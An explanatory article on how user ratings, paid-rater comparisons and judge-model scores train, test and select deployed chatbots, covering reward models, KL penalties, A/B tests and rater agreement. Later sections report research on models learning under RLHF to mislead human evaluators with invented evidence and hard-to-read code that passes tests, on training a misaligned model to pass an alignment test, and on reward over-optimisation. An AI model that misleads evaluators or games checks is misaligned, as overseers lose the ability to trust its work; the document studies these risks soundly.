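# User feedback, rater judgements and model-graded ratings as training signals in deployed AI

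## How a deployed model is trained, tested and updated

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The companies that run these models change them often, and they collect judgements of the models' answers to guide the changes. These judgements come from users, from paid raters who follow written instructions, and from other AI models that grade the answers. Developers can use any of these judgements to adjust the model's weights during training, to decide which version to release, or both.

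This section follows one update from start to finish. Outsiders know the standard stages mainly from older published recipes and from open models. The researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026, hereafter the RLHF Book) that the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not release full details.

### From text predictor to assistant

The update starts from a pretrained model, or base model, which developers have trained to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with what looks like leftover text from a web page, including dated news items, a search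 line and an encyclopedia sentence about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Those later stages are called post-training, and they usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and continue the next-token training on them. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the error that training reduces, so the model learns to reply rather than to imitate users. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by models.

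Supervised fine-tuning needs a finished answer for the model to copy, and it has no direct way to convey that one acceptable answer is better than another. Verdicts can provide that information.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good answer or score one. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a numerical score for an output, called the reward signal, which training pushes the model to increase. Developers therefore train a reward model on past judgements to predict how someone would judge a new answer. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score.

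The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time.

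Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a judge chose one and rejected the other. They minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs, where r is the score the model gives an answer. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the pair's loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change its weights the most.

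Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The score also predicts what the judges would choose, including any habits they had. If they tended to pick longer answers, length will raise the score. These predictions are rough. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), citing papers from 2022, puts the usual ceiling at 60 to 75% agreement with verdicts that developers had held back from training.

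Some training methods do not use a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers directly, which is often possible for mathematics and code. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on pairs of compared responses.

### Write, score, adjust

Reinforcement learning begins once the reward model is trained. A program takes a prompt from a stored set, the language model writes one or more answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token to match an ideal answer, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for the whole answer and doesn't require anyone to supply an ideal one. InstructGPT's developers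 used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Without some restraint, training a model to raise its reward-model score tends to go wrong. The scores are reliable only for text that resembles the answers in the reward model's training comparisons, and a model trained to keep raising its score will eventually produce text that does not. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. The RLHF Book lists some extreme symptoms, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly incorrect answer.

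The usual guard is a penalty for drifting. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For the answers that the current model writes, a program compares how probable each answer is under the current weights and under the frozen ones. The average difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and training then maximises

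average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is a number that the developers choose. In plain words, an answer that the starting model would almost never have given must earn a much higher score before it is worth learning.

How much β matters is easy to underestimate. In a lecture for his course on post-training, Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the ideal result of this trade-off: take each answer's original probability, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer should end up with about 73% of their combined probability, which matches the share of judges who would prefer it. With β = 0.1 the odds become roughly 22,000 to 1, and the other answer all but disappears. A taste that about a quarter of the judges did not share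 has become what nearly every user gets. (Real training runs stop short of the ideal, but this is the direction in which they push.)

As of 2026, most training on human preferences still includes some form of this penalty, according to the RLHF Book, but developers of models for reasoning and tool use have been dropping it. Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 don't include it. He adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That is a decent reason to relax the penalty when a program checks the answers, but not when training uses verdicts from users or raters, because those usually enter training through a learned reward model.

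Rejection sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model. Developers have the language model write several answers to each prompt, score them all with the reward model, keep the best and run supervised fine-tuning on those. The rule for choosing which answers to keep matters, as Lambert shows in a toy case with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, including a mediocre answer to the fifth that scored 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall takes two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, so the model isn't trained on the prompt where it did worst. Lambert also suggests training a second model on randomly picked answers as a check. If the model trained on the reward model's picks does no better, the reward model is adding nothing on those prompts.

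Best-of-N sampling, a similar method, generates and scores answers in the same way but returns the top-scoring one to the user without changing the model's weights.

Developers combine training methods freely. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, in four stages. The company started with supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next, it used rejection sampling to build a new set of about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. The last stage was reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models trained on preferences.

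### From candidate to release

This work produces multiple candidate versions of the model. Teams often repeat a run at several learning rates (which set the size of each weight adjustment) and keep the saved version that does best on a set of tests. Some teams train specialised models and merge their weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's developers often test many small training changes separately before combining them into one model.

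Offline tests, which involve no live users, come next. They may include exam-style benchmarks, conversations scored by raters or judge models, and checks for unsafe behaviour. The candidate must not have trained on the test material, or the results will mean little. For the character chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's developers kept the user conversations they sampled for testing completely separate from those they sampled for training. Every candidate should also face the same test. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which developers freeze a simulated test so that the cases don't change, then inspect each candidate's transcripts. They compare a candidate with the deployed version in live service only after both stages.

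That live comparison is often an A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the version. The company chooses which results to measure. *InitGen* (2026), which describes a component that suggests questions when a user opens an assistant, measures clicks per suggestion shown.

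A company can also limit the damage from a bad candidate by sending it only a small share of traffic at first. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), on AI systems for businesses, describes giving the new version perhaps 10% of live traffic while the old one serves the rest, and then either switching over or rolling back automatically. The paper recommends this live stage because a fix can do well on a curated test set and still fail on the unusual inputs that real customers send.

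If the candidate passes, it is released to all users, and their conversations with it provide data for the next update. *InitGen* retrains its suggestion model every day on new interactions. *CARE* continuously inspects live conversations and uses confirmed failures for learning, while reserving the frozen test for measurement. The deployed version therefore shapes its successor's training data, since users can react only to the answers they received.

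### Inner and outer loops

This sequence contains two loops, one much faster than the other. The inner loop is the automated process within one training run that scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights accordingly. The outer loop is the slower process in which developers compare trained versions, change the data, the reward weights or the instructions, and decide what to release. These loops are distinct from "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in the safety literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses "inner alignment" for whether the goal inside a trained model matches the training objective, and "outer alignment" for whether that objective matches what the programmers intended.

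The inner loop needs a number for every output it scores, but in the outer loop developers can use any evidence they choose to consider, such as test results, an A/B test, complaints or a tester's hunch. The two loops also affect each other. Lambert and Calandra use the phrase "outer loop of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) for the step in which developers train the next reward model on user data, and they describe it as a second feedback loop around the reinforcement learning. What users did with the last version therefore helps determine the score that the next version is trained to maximize.

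Loops can be nested more than two deep. *No Second Run* (2026) used an even slower "recipe loop" around pretraining itself. It stopped one pilot run at 1 trillion tokens and another at 3 trillion, measured how much post-training could improve the resulting models, and used the findings to adjust the recipe for the main run.

"Inner" and "outer" are relative labels, and different teams apply them to different loops. In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent runs both loops of a training system. In the inner loop, the agent writes instructions for a teacher model and selects the best of the teacher's work as examples, without changing any weights. The outer loop trains the student model's weights and returns the student's test results to the agent. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the inner loop is an agent testing and revising its own work, and the outer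 loop is a separate judge grading submissions against hidden cases.

With an unfamiliar system, it is safer to ask what each pass through a feedback loop changes than to rely on the builders' name for the loop. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a fast loop inside a slow one. In the fast loop, experts revise the agent's prompts after judge models score test conversations. The slow loop consists of A/B tests and business metrics. The experts respond to verdicts from both judge models and customers by revising prompts, not a model's weights.

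## How to classify a feedback signal

The loop a verdict belongs to depends on what the verdict changes, not on whether it came from a user, a paid rater or an AI grader. The same thumbs-up from a user can help train the reward model whose scores reinforcement learning pushes up, or it can be one of thousands of taps counted in an A/B test. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of design guidance from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, makes a similar distinction for feedback that users give deliberately. A team can review it for themes and change the product, or feed it directly into the model as a signal.

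### Five questions

Five questions are enough to place almost any signal:

1. Who gives the verdict: a user, a paid rater, an expert or another model?
2. What does the verdict cover: one answer, a whole conversation or a version of the model?
3. What does it change: the model's weights, the training data, the reward weights (how much each of several reward signals counts towards the total) or the decision to release?
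4. How long after the output does it arrive?
5. Can the model's behaviour change the judge, or the judge's next verdict?

Whether a signal belongs to the inner or outer loop depends on what the verdict changes. It belongs to the inner loop if a training run uses the verdict, or a learned prediction of it, to adjust the model's weights, and to the outer loop if developers act on the verdict themselves. The answers to the other four questions help show how much information the signal carries and how it is likely to mislead.

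*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) has a finer classification than this, with nine dimensions based on a survey of 141 papers. These include whether people volunteer their feedback or respond to a request, whether they judge one thing alone or compare several, and whether they judge a single action or the system's behaviour as a whole. But the framework covers only human feedback used to train a reward model, so it has no dimension for what the feedback changes.

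The question about changing the judge refers to lasting changes, not to the effect every answer has on its own rating. A user who has had a month of flattering answers may come to expect them and mark down a blunt one. Users who hate the answers may leave, which raises the average rating even though no answer has improved. A judge model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier answers applies the same standard to the thousandth answer as to the first.

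Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in content recommendation, where the choice of content can change users' tastes or drive them away. They built a toy environment and added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns based on its results. Strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the population of users they served. This is weak evidence about chatbots, but a company that keeps whichever version brings the most users back is also running an outer process, which can also favour a version because of its effect on users.

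### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart reaction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company interprets as a judgement, such as accepting suggested code, rewording a request or returning the next day. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), explicit feedback is the easiest to learn from, but implicit feedback is often much more readily available and may convey more detailed preferences.

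Metz and colleagues express the difference between explicit and implicit feedback formally. A fixed rule can turn a button press into a number, for example by counting a thumbs-up as 1. Implicit feedback first needs a statistical model to interpret it, and the interpretation can be wrong. Google PAIR warns that someone who interacts with content may be trying to dismiss it or giving in to a moment's curiosity. Similarly, a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite most of it.

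Authors disagree about which feedback is explicit and which is implicit. Google PAIR counts comments in an open text box as explicit, but Metz and colleagues classify natural language as implicit because a program has to interpret it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart reactions to Meta's chatbot implicit, although a user has to press and hold a message and then pick the heart, which makes the reaction explicit by the ordinary definition. Some actions are both explicit and implicit. With a public "like", a user deliberately tells other people something and also gives a recommendation system data to tune on.

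Explicit feedback may not be representative. Thumbs ratings are optional, and Metz and colleagues point out that someone who bothers to give one probably feels strongly about the answer. A company knows how it chose the answers its paid raters judge, but users decide for themselves which answers to rate. A missing rating is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the answer was fine or that the user never looked for the button.

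### Ten signals compared

The table applies the five questions to ten common signals. It lists each signal's usual role, but a company can use almost any of them for something else.

| Signal | Judge | What the verdict covers | What it usually changes | Arrives after | Can the model change the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | User | One answer | Weights, through a reward model (inner); release, through an A/B average (outer) | Seconds or minutes | Yes, by shaping what users expect |
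| Heart reaction | User | One answer | Weights, through a reward model (inner); release (outer) | Seconds or minutes | Yes, as with thumbs |
| Accepted code | Programmer using the tool | One suggestion | Weights (inner); release (outer) | Seconds | Yes, by building trust or a habit of accepting |
| Next-day return | User, without intending a verdict | A day's use | Release (outer) | A day | Yes, and unhappy users drop out |
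| Paid comparison | Paid rater | Two answers to one prompt | Weights, through a reward model (inner); release, if the answers come from rival versions (outer) | Seconds in a live chat, weeks for a stored one | A little, through familiarity |
| Expert tester's impression | Employee or contractor | A model version | Release (outer) | Hours or days | A little, through familiarity |
| Judge-model reward | AI model | One answer | Weights (inner) | Seconds | No, unless developers retrain it on the model's outputs |
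| Judge-model test score | AI model | A version, through its answers to set prompts | Release or the next round of data (outer) | Minutes or hours | No, with the same exception |
| Public leaderboard vote | Visitor to a public comparison site | Two anonymous models' answers | Which version developers favour (outer) | Seconds, though a ranking takes many votes | Yes, by shaping tastes |
| User complaint | User | Anything from one answer to the whole product | Tests, data or instructions (outer) | Minutes to months | Yes, and some users stop complaining and leave |

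The two entries for judge models show why the source of a verdict is a poor guide to how to classify it. The same judge model, using the same rubric (a written list of criteria), can score an answer 7 out of 10 in both cases. The score is part of the inner loop if a training program uses it to adjust the weights, and part of the outer loop if developers average it with other scores to compare two finished candidates.

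Some signals fit one loop much better than the other. If a user receives twenty answers on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, the return doesn't show which answer led to it, so it is a poor basis for scoring single answers. Han and colleagues caution that signals with little connection to particular responses, and very long-term ones such as retention, can be much harder to model. An A/B test avoids this problem because it only has to compare versions.

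An expert tester's impression is hard to use in the inner loop because it is not a score. In 2025, for example, some of OpenAI's testers reported that a candidate version of GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. A manager could still act on a remark like that the same day.

### One thumbs-down, five routes

A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The chatbot gives a long answer that recommends bleach, which damages wool, and the user taps thumbs-down without adding a comment.

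The company can store the question, the answer and the tap as one training example for a reward model. The tap slightly changes the reward model's predictions, so the inner loop uses a learned version of the user's verdict. A single example cannot show whether the user objected to the bleach, the length or the tone. Thousands of examples might, if those features vary separately. If most of the disliked answers happen to be long, the reward model may learn to penalize length, and the chatbot may then give shorter answers that still recommend bleach.

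Developers can instead use the tap as a filter and drop the conversation from the data for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. This changes the training data, so it is part of the outer loop. The chatbot doesn't train on the bad answer, but it also gets no signal that bleach was wrong. If the chatbot picked up the bleach advice during pretraining, it may well keep that advice.

If the user is in an A/B test, the tap counts towards the average for the version that wrote the answer. If that version gets 3 thumbs-downs per 1,000 answers and its rival gets 2, the developers may release the rival, perhaps for reasons unrelated to rugs. This is the bluntest form of the outer loop because it selects a whole version, with all its good and bad behaviours, and the rival might recommend bleach too. The tap doesn't change either version's weights.

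Someone at the company might read the conversation, notice the bleach and write a new test. The test could include questions about stains on wool, silk and leather, with a check that the answers warn against bleach. This is also outer-loop work, and it may preserve more of what the user knew than the other routes, because a person has worked out what went wrong. The chatbot learns nothing until developers respond to a failed test, for example by adding training examples about delicate fabrics. If they copy the test questions themselves into the training data, passing the test will no longer show that the chatbot has learned anything general.

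The product can also use the tap to update a personal memory. It might save a note such as "prefers short answers" and add it to the text that the model reads in that user's later chats. This route is in neither loop, because no weights change and other users see no difference. The note affects the model's answers only while it is in that text. It may also be wrong, since this user may have been happy with the length and annoyed about the rug.

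OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that prepared daily updates for each user. Users could rate the updates with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the product remembered for next time, and could view and delete their feedback history. Deleting stored feedback is much easier than removing one person's influence from a model already trained on their feedback.

A company can use the same tap in several of these ways at once, and the user will seldom know which. Google PAIR notes that a "show less of this" button may only filter what appears on the screen, without tuning the model. It advises product teams to tell users when their feedback will take effect and whether it will change their own results or everyone's.

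### Borderline cases

Rejection sampling is a borderline case because it changes the model through the training data, but it belongs in the inner loop. Once developers have set the rule, the score alone determines which newly generated answers the model is trained to imitate. The thumbs-down filter, by contrast, only removes old conversations from a set developers assembled, without adding better ones.

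*CharacterFlywheel* shows how small this difference can be. Meta's developers built a new rejection-sampling set for each version of their character chatbots. They drew answers from several models, including larger ones that they never deployed, and kept the best answer to a prompt only if its score passed a threshold. The scoring included predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. This is an unusually slow inner loop, because the scoring took place once per version rather than at every training step. Outside this loop, the developers made choices about prompts and thresholds.

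Tuning the reward weights after a test combines both loops. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Meta chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted heart reactions (0, 0.1 and 0.3), then compared them in an A/B test. Within each run, the scores adjusted the model automatically, while choosing among the finished runs was part of the outer loop. The model trained on predicted hearts, and the developers then counted real ones in the test. More hearts in the A/B test would confirm that the training had worked as intended, but not that hearts were the right thing to pursue.

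Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, does not change the model's weights. It belongs to the outer loop because developers change the product for everyone in response to what they have seen. It is also fast. When OpenAI decided to reverse a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began the full return to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Personal memory works similarly, by adding text, but it affects only one user.

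A reward model can also serve as a release gate, a test or threshold that a version must pass before it goes to users. Meta's heart-prediction model has been used as both. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten chatbot versions and the live rate of hearts, but those versions had not been trained directly on hearts. Once a version has been trained to raise the score, a high score is weaker evidence that users will like it.

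*CharacterFlywheel* describes some precautions against this, including separate test conversations and a different reward model for evaluation. The evaluation model compares two answers side by side, while the one used in reinforcement learning scores each answer separately. Testing on new conversations helps show whether a chatbot has merely adapted to its training prompts, but it is less useful for detecting the reward model's mistakes, which can inflate scores on those conversations too. Both reward models learned from the same rater comparisons, so the evaluation model probably makes some of the same mistakes. One version of the chatbot won 70.7% of a reward model's comparisons on user conversations, yet a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9% in live testing.

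### What depends on the loop

The inner loop needs far more verdicts than users supply. Han and colleagues describe training runs on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or more than a million examples. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They never saw the new answers it wrote during training, so a reward model had to score all of them.

The A/B test measured real users' reactions, but in much less detail. Each version answered at least a million prompts, which at the baseline rate means roughly 1,000 hearts, and the test combined these into a single rate of hearts per version. The outer loop therefore uses real reactions to accept or reject a whole bundle of changes, while the inner loop can shape small details of wording using a very large number of predictions. A company can break the results down by topic or type of user, but each subgroup then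 has fewer reactions.

The loops also cover different lengths of time. For reinforcement learning, *CharacterFlywheel* used fixed, partial conversations and optimised only the final response. Its A/B tests ran for seven days. A chatbot habit that charms people at first but irritates them by the third day could score well in training and still be caught in the A/B test. If people tired of it only after three months, it could pass both. Complaints might eventually reveal the problem, but by then the company may have made several other changes and have trouble finding the cause.

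The loop also affects whether developers still have an independent check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives an example with invented numbers in which 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones pass, so developers who discard every model that fails and keep the first that passes have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

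Now suppose the developers train the model on the test, penalising it for failing. If a misaligned model needs only a tiny change in its weights to pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model will then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay near 10%. The post therefore argues for keeping such a test out of training. It says developers can also overfit to a reserved test, because they use earlier results to decide what to try next, but that this is a much smaller problem in practice.

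A reply on the same site, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that holding a test back is not always best. Its argument rests on Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = (P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)) × odds that any model is aligned

Training on the test may shrink the ratio in brackets, but it may also make aligned models more common to begin with. In the example above, the reserved test gives 9 × 1/9, or even odds. If training on the test reduced the ratio to 1, making the test useless, the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to do equally well. According to the reply, this trade can be worthwhile, especially if the test influences a model early, before it is capable enough to cheat.

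Both posts concern alignment tests, but the same trade-off applies to ordinary feedback. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may improve it, but also makes those ratings less useful for checking whether it has improved. A company that puts user reactions, rater comparisons and judge-model scores into the reward can still measure all of them before release, but it will need other evidence to find problems they all miss.

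## Judgements by paid raters

Before paid raters compare answers, the company chooses the prompts and writes instructions describing what it considers a good answer. InstructGPT is a useful example because OpenAI's researchers published parts of these instructions, along with details of who the raters were and how often they agreed.

### From instructions to a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the team's own, and how they answered delicate prompts. Raters who passed received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

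Raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, using instructions that gave examples of each. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the answer should correct the premise rather than say the matter was unclear. When the three aims conflicted, raters put helpfulness first in producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To train the model to put harmlessness first, the researchers would have had to decide when it should refuse, which they left for later work.

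Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each prompt came with four to nine answers, and a rater who ordered nine answers produced 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap, since each of the nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The resulting reward model had 6 billion parameters.

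Instructions to raters can lead a model to hedge even when caution isn't needed. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a reply that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favour them too.

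### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two answers. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Disagreement between raters limits how well any reward model can predict one rater's choices. If every comparison has a majority view and each rater sides with it with the same probability, p, two raters agree when both side with the majority or both go against it. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p ≈ 0.84, so a model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual rater only 84% of the time. If raters were instead unanimous on some comparisons and chose at random, with equal probability, on the rest, the limit would be about 73%.

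In a test that split the raters into five groups, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. The models were about as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater would have been.

Some of this disagreement can be reduced. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, though some people may have just given way to others. Using the majority verdict of three raters instead of a single rater's raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

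To save money, OpenAI collected only one rater's judgement for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, since three would have cost roughly three times as much. A single judgement does not show whether the choice was obvious, close, careless or based on a minority taste, and the reward model trains on all four in the same way.

### What raters see and what users know

Paid raters have several advantages over users. A company can send them prompts in rare languages, risky requests or prompts that the last version of the model handled badly, whereas users only rate answers to their own questions. Raters see several answers to the same prompt, so a difficult question does not drag down the score of a good answer. They can also say which fault they found, and check facts if the company pays for the time.

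But raters judge answers to questions they did not ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who has only read the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted, and raters marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. A rater can judge whether the chatbot's advice about the stained wool rug looks right, but only the rug's owner will find out whether it worked.

The raters were also a narrow group. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about their backgrounds, three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to these raters' preferences, as shaped by the researchers' instructions and the context of paid work.

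Most respondents enjoyed the work, though some found it repetitive. A rater who has read long answers all afternoon will probably start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident tone.

Developers have also needed a different kind of judgement from raters since 2022. According to the RLHF Book, post-training in 2026 uses programs to supply the reward for problems with checkable answers, while human preferences mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A company has no answer key for checking its raters' judgements of those qualities.

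### Answers that fool raters

If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training can make those answers more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction or reward designed to encourage deception. They chose two tasks for which they had correct answers: programming problems and two-choice questions about long stories. For each task, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and asked people to judge its work before and after reinforcement learning.

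For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

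The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
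|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its accuracy rose and its mistakes fooled people far less often.

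The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the story results. They found that the training code had cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that this made 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, which did not see the story at all, had no way to recognise one. This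 left persuasive writing as the main way to get a higher score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often the repaired model's remaining mistakes would fool people.

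In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that common training software also cuts long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, since companies do use hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, which a company would normally treat as a bug.

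The criticism weakens the programming result less. The code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. Still, the result depends on ten students, and its p-value of 0.049 barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is decent evidence that training can lead a model to exploit the limits of a rater's checks, but weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

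AI assistance might make raters harder to fool. Wen and colleagues mention several proposed methods, including having models criticise an answer, write test cases, split a task into smaller parts or debate each other in front of the rater. They note that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here.

### Over-optimising the reward model

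Even perfect raters would not solve the whole problem, because a reward model only approximates their verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training exploits the difference. Human verdicts would have cost too much for all their measurements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

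The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's reward is 0, then

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the first curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. They attribute β mainly to answers becoming less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better among typical answers, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

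The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at

d = α / 2β

The reward peaks at α²/4β. At twice the peak's distance d from the starting model, the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n, which equals d², is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, while reaching zero would take about 200 billion. With these values, a company using best-of-n would never see the reward fall to zero.

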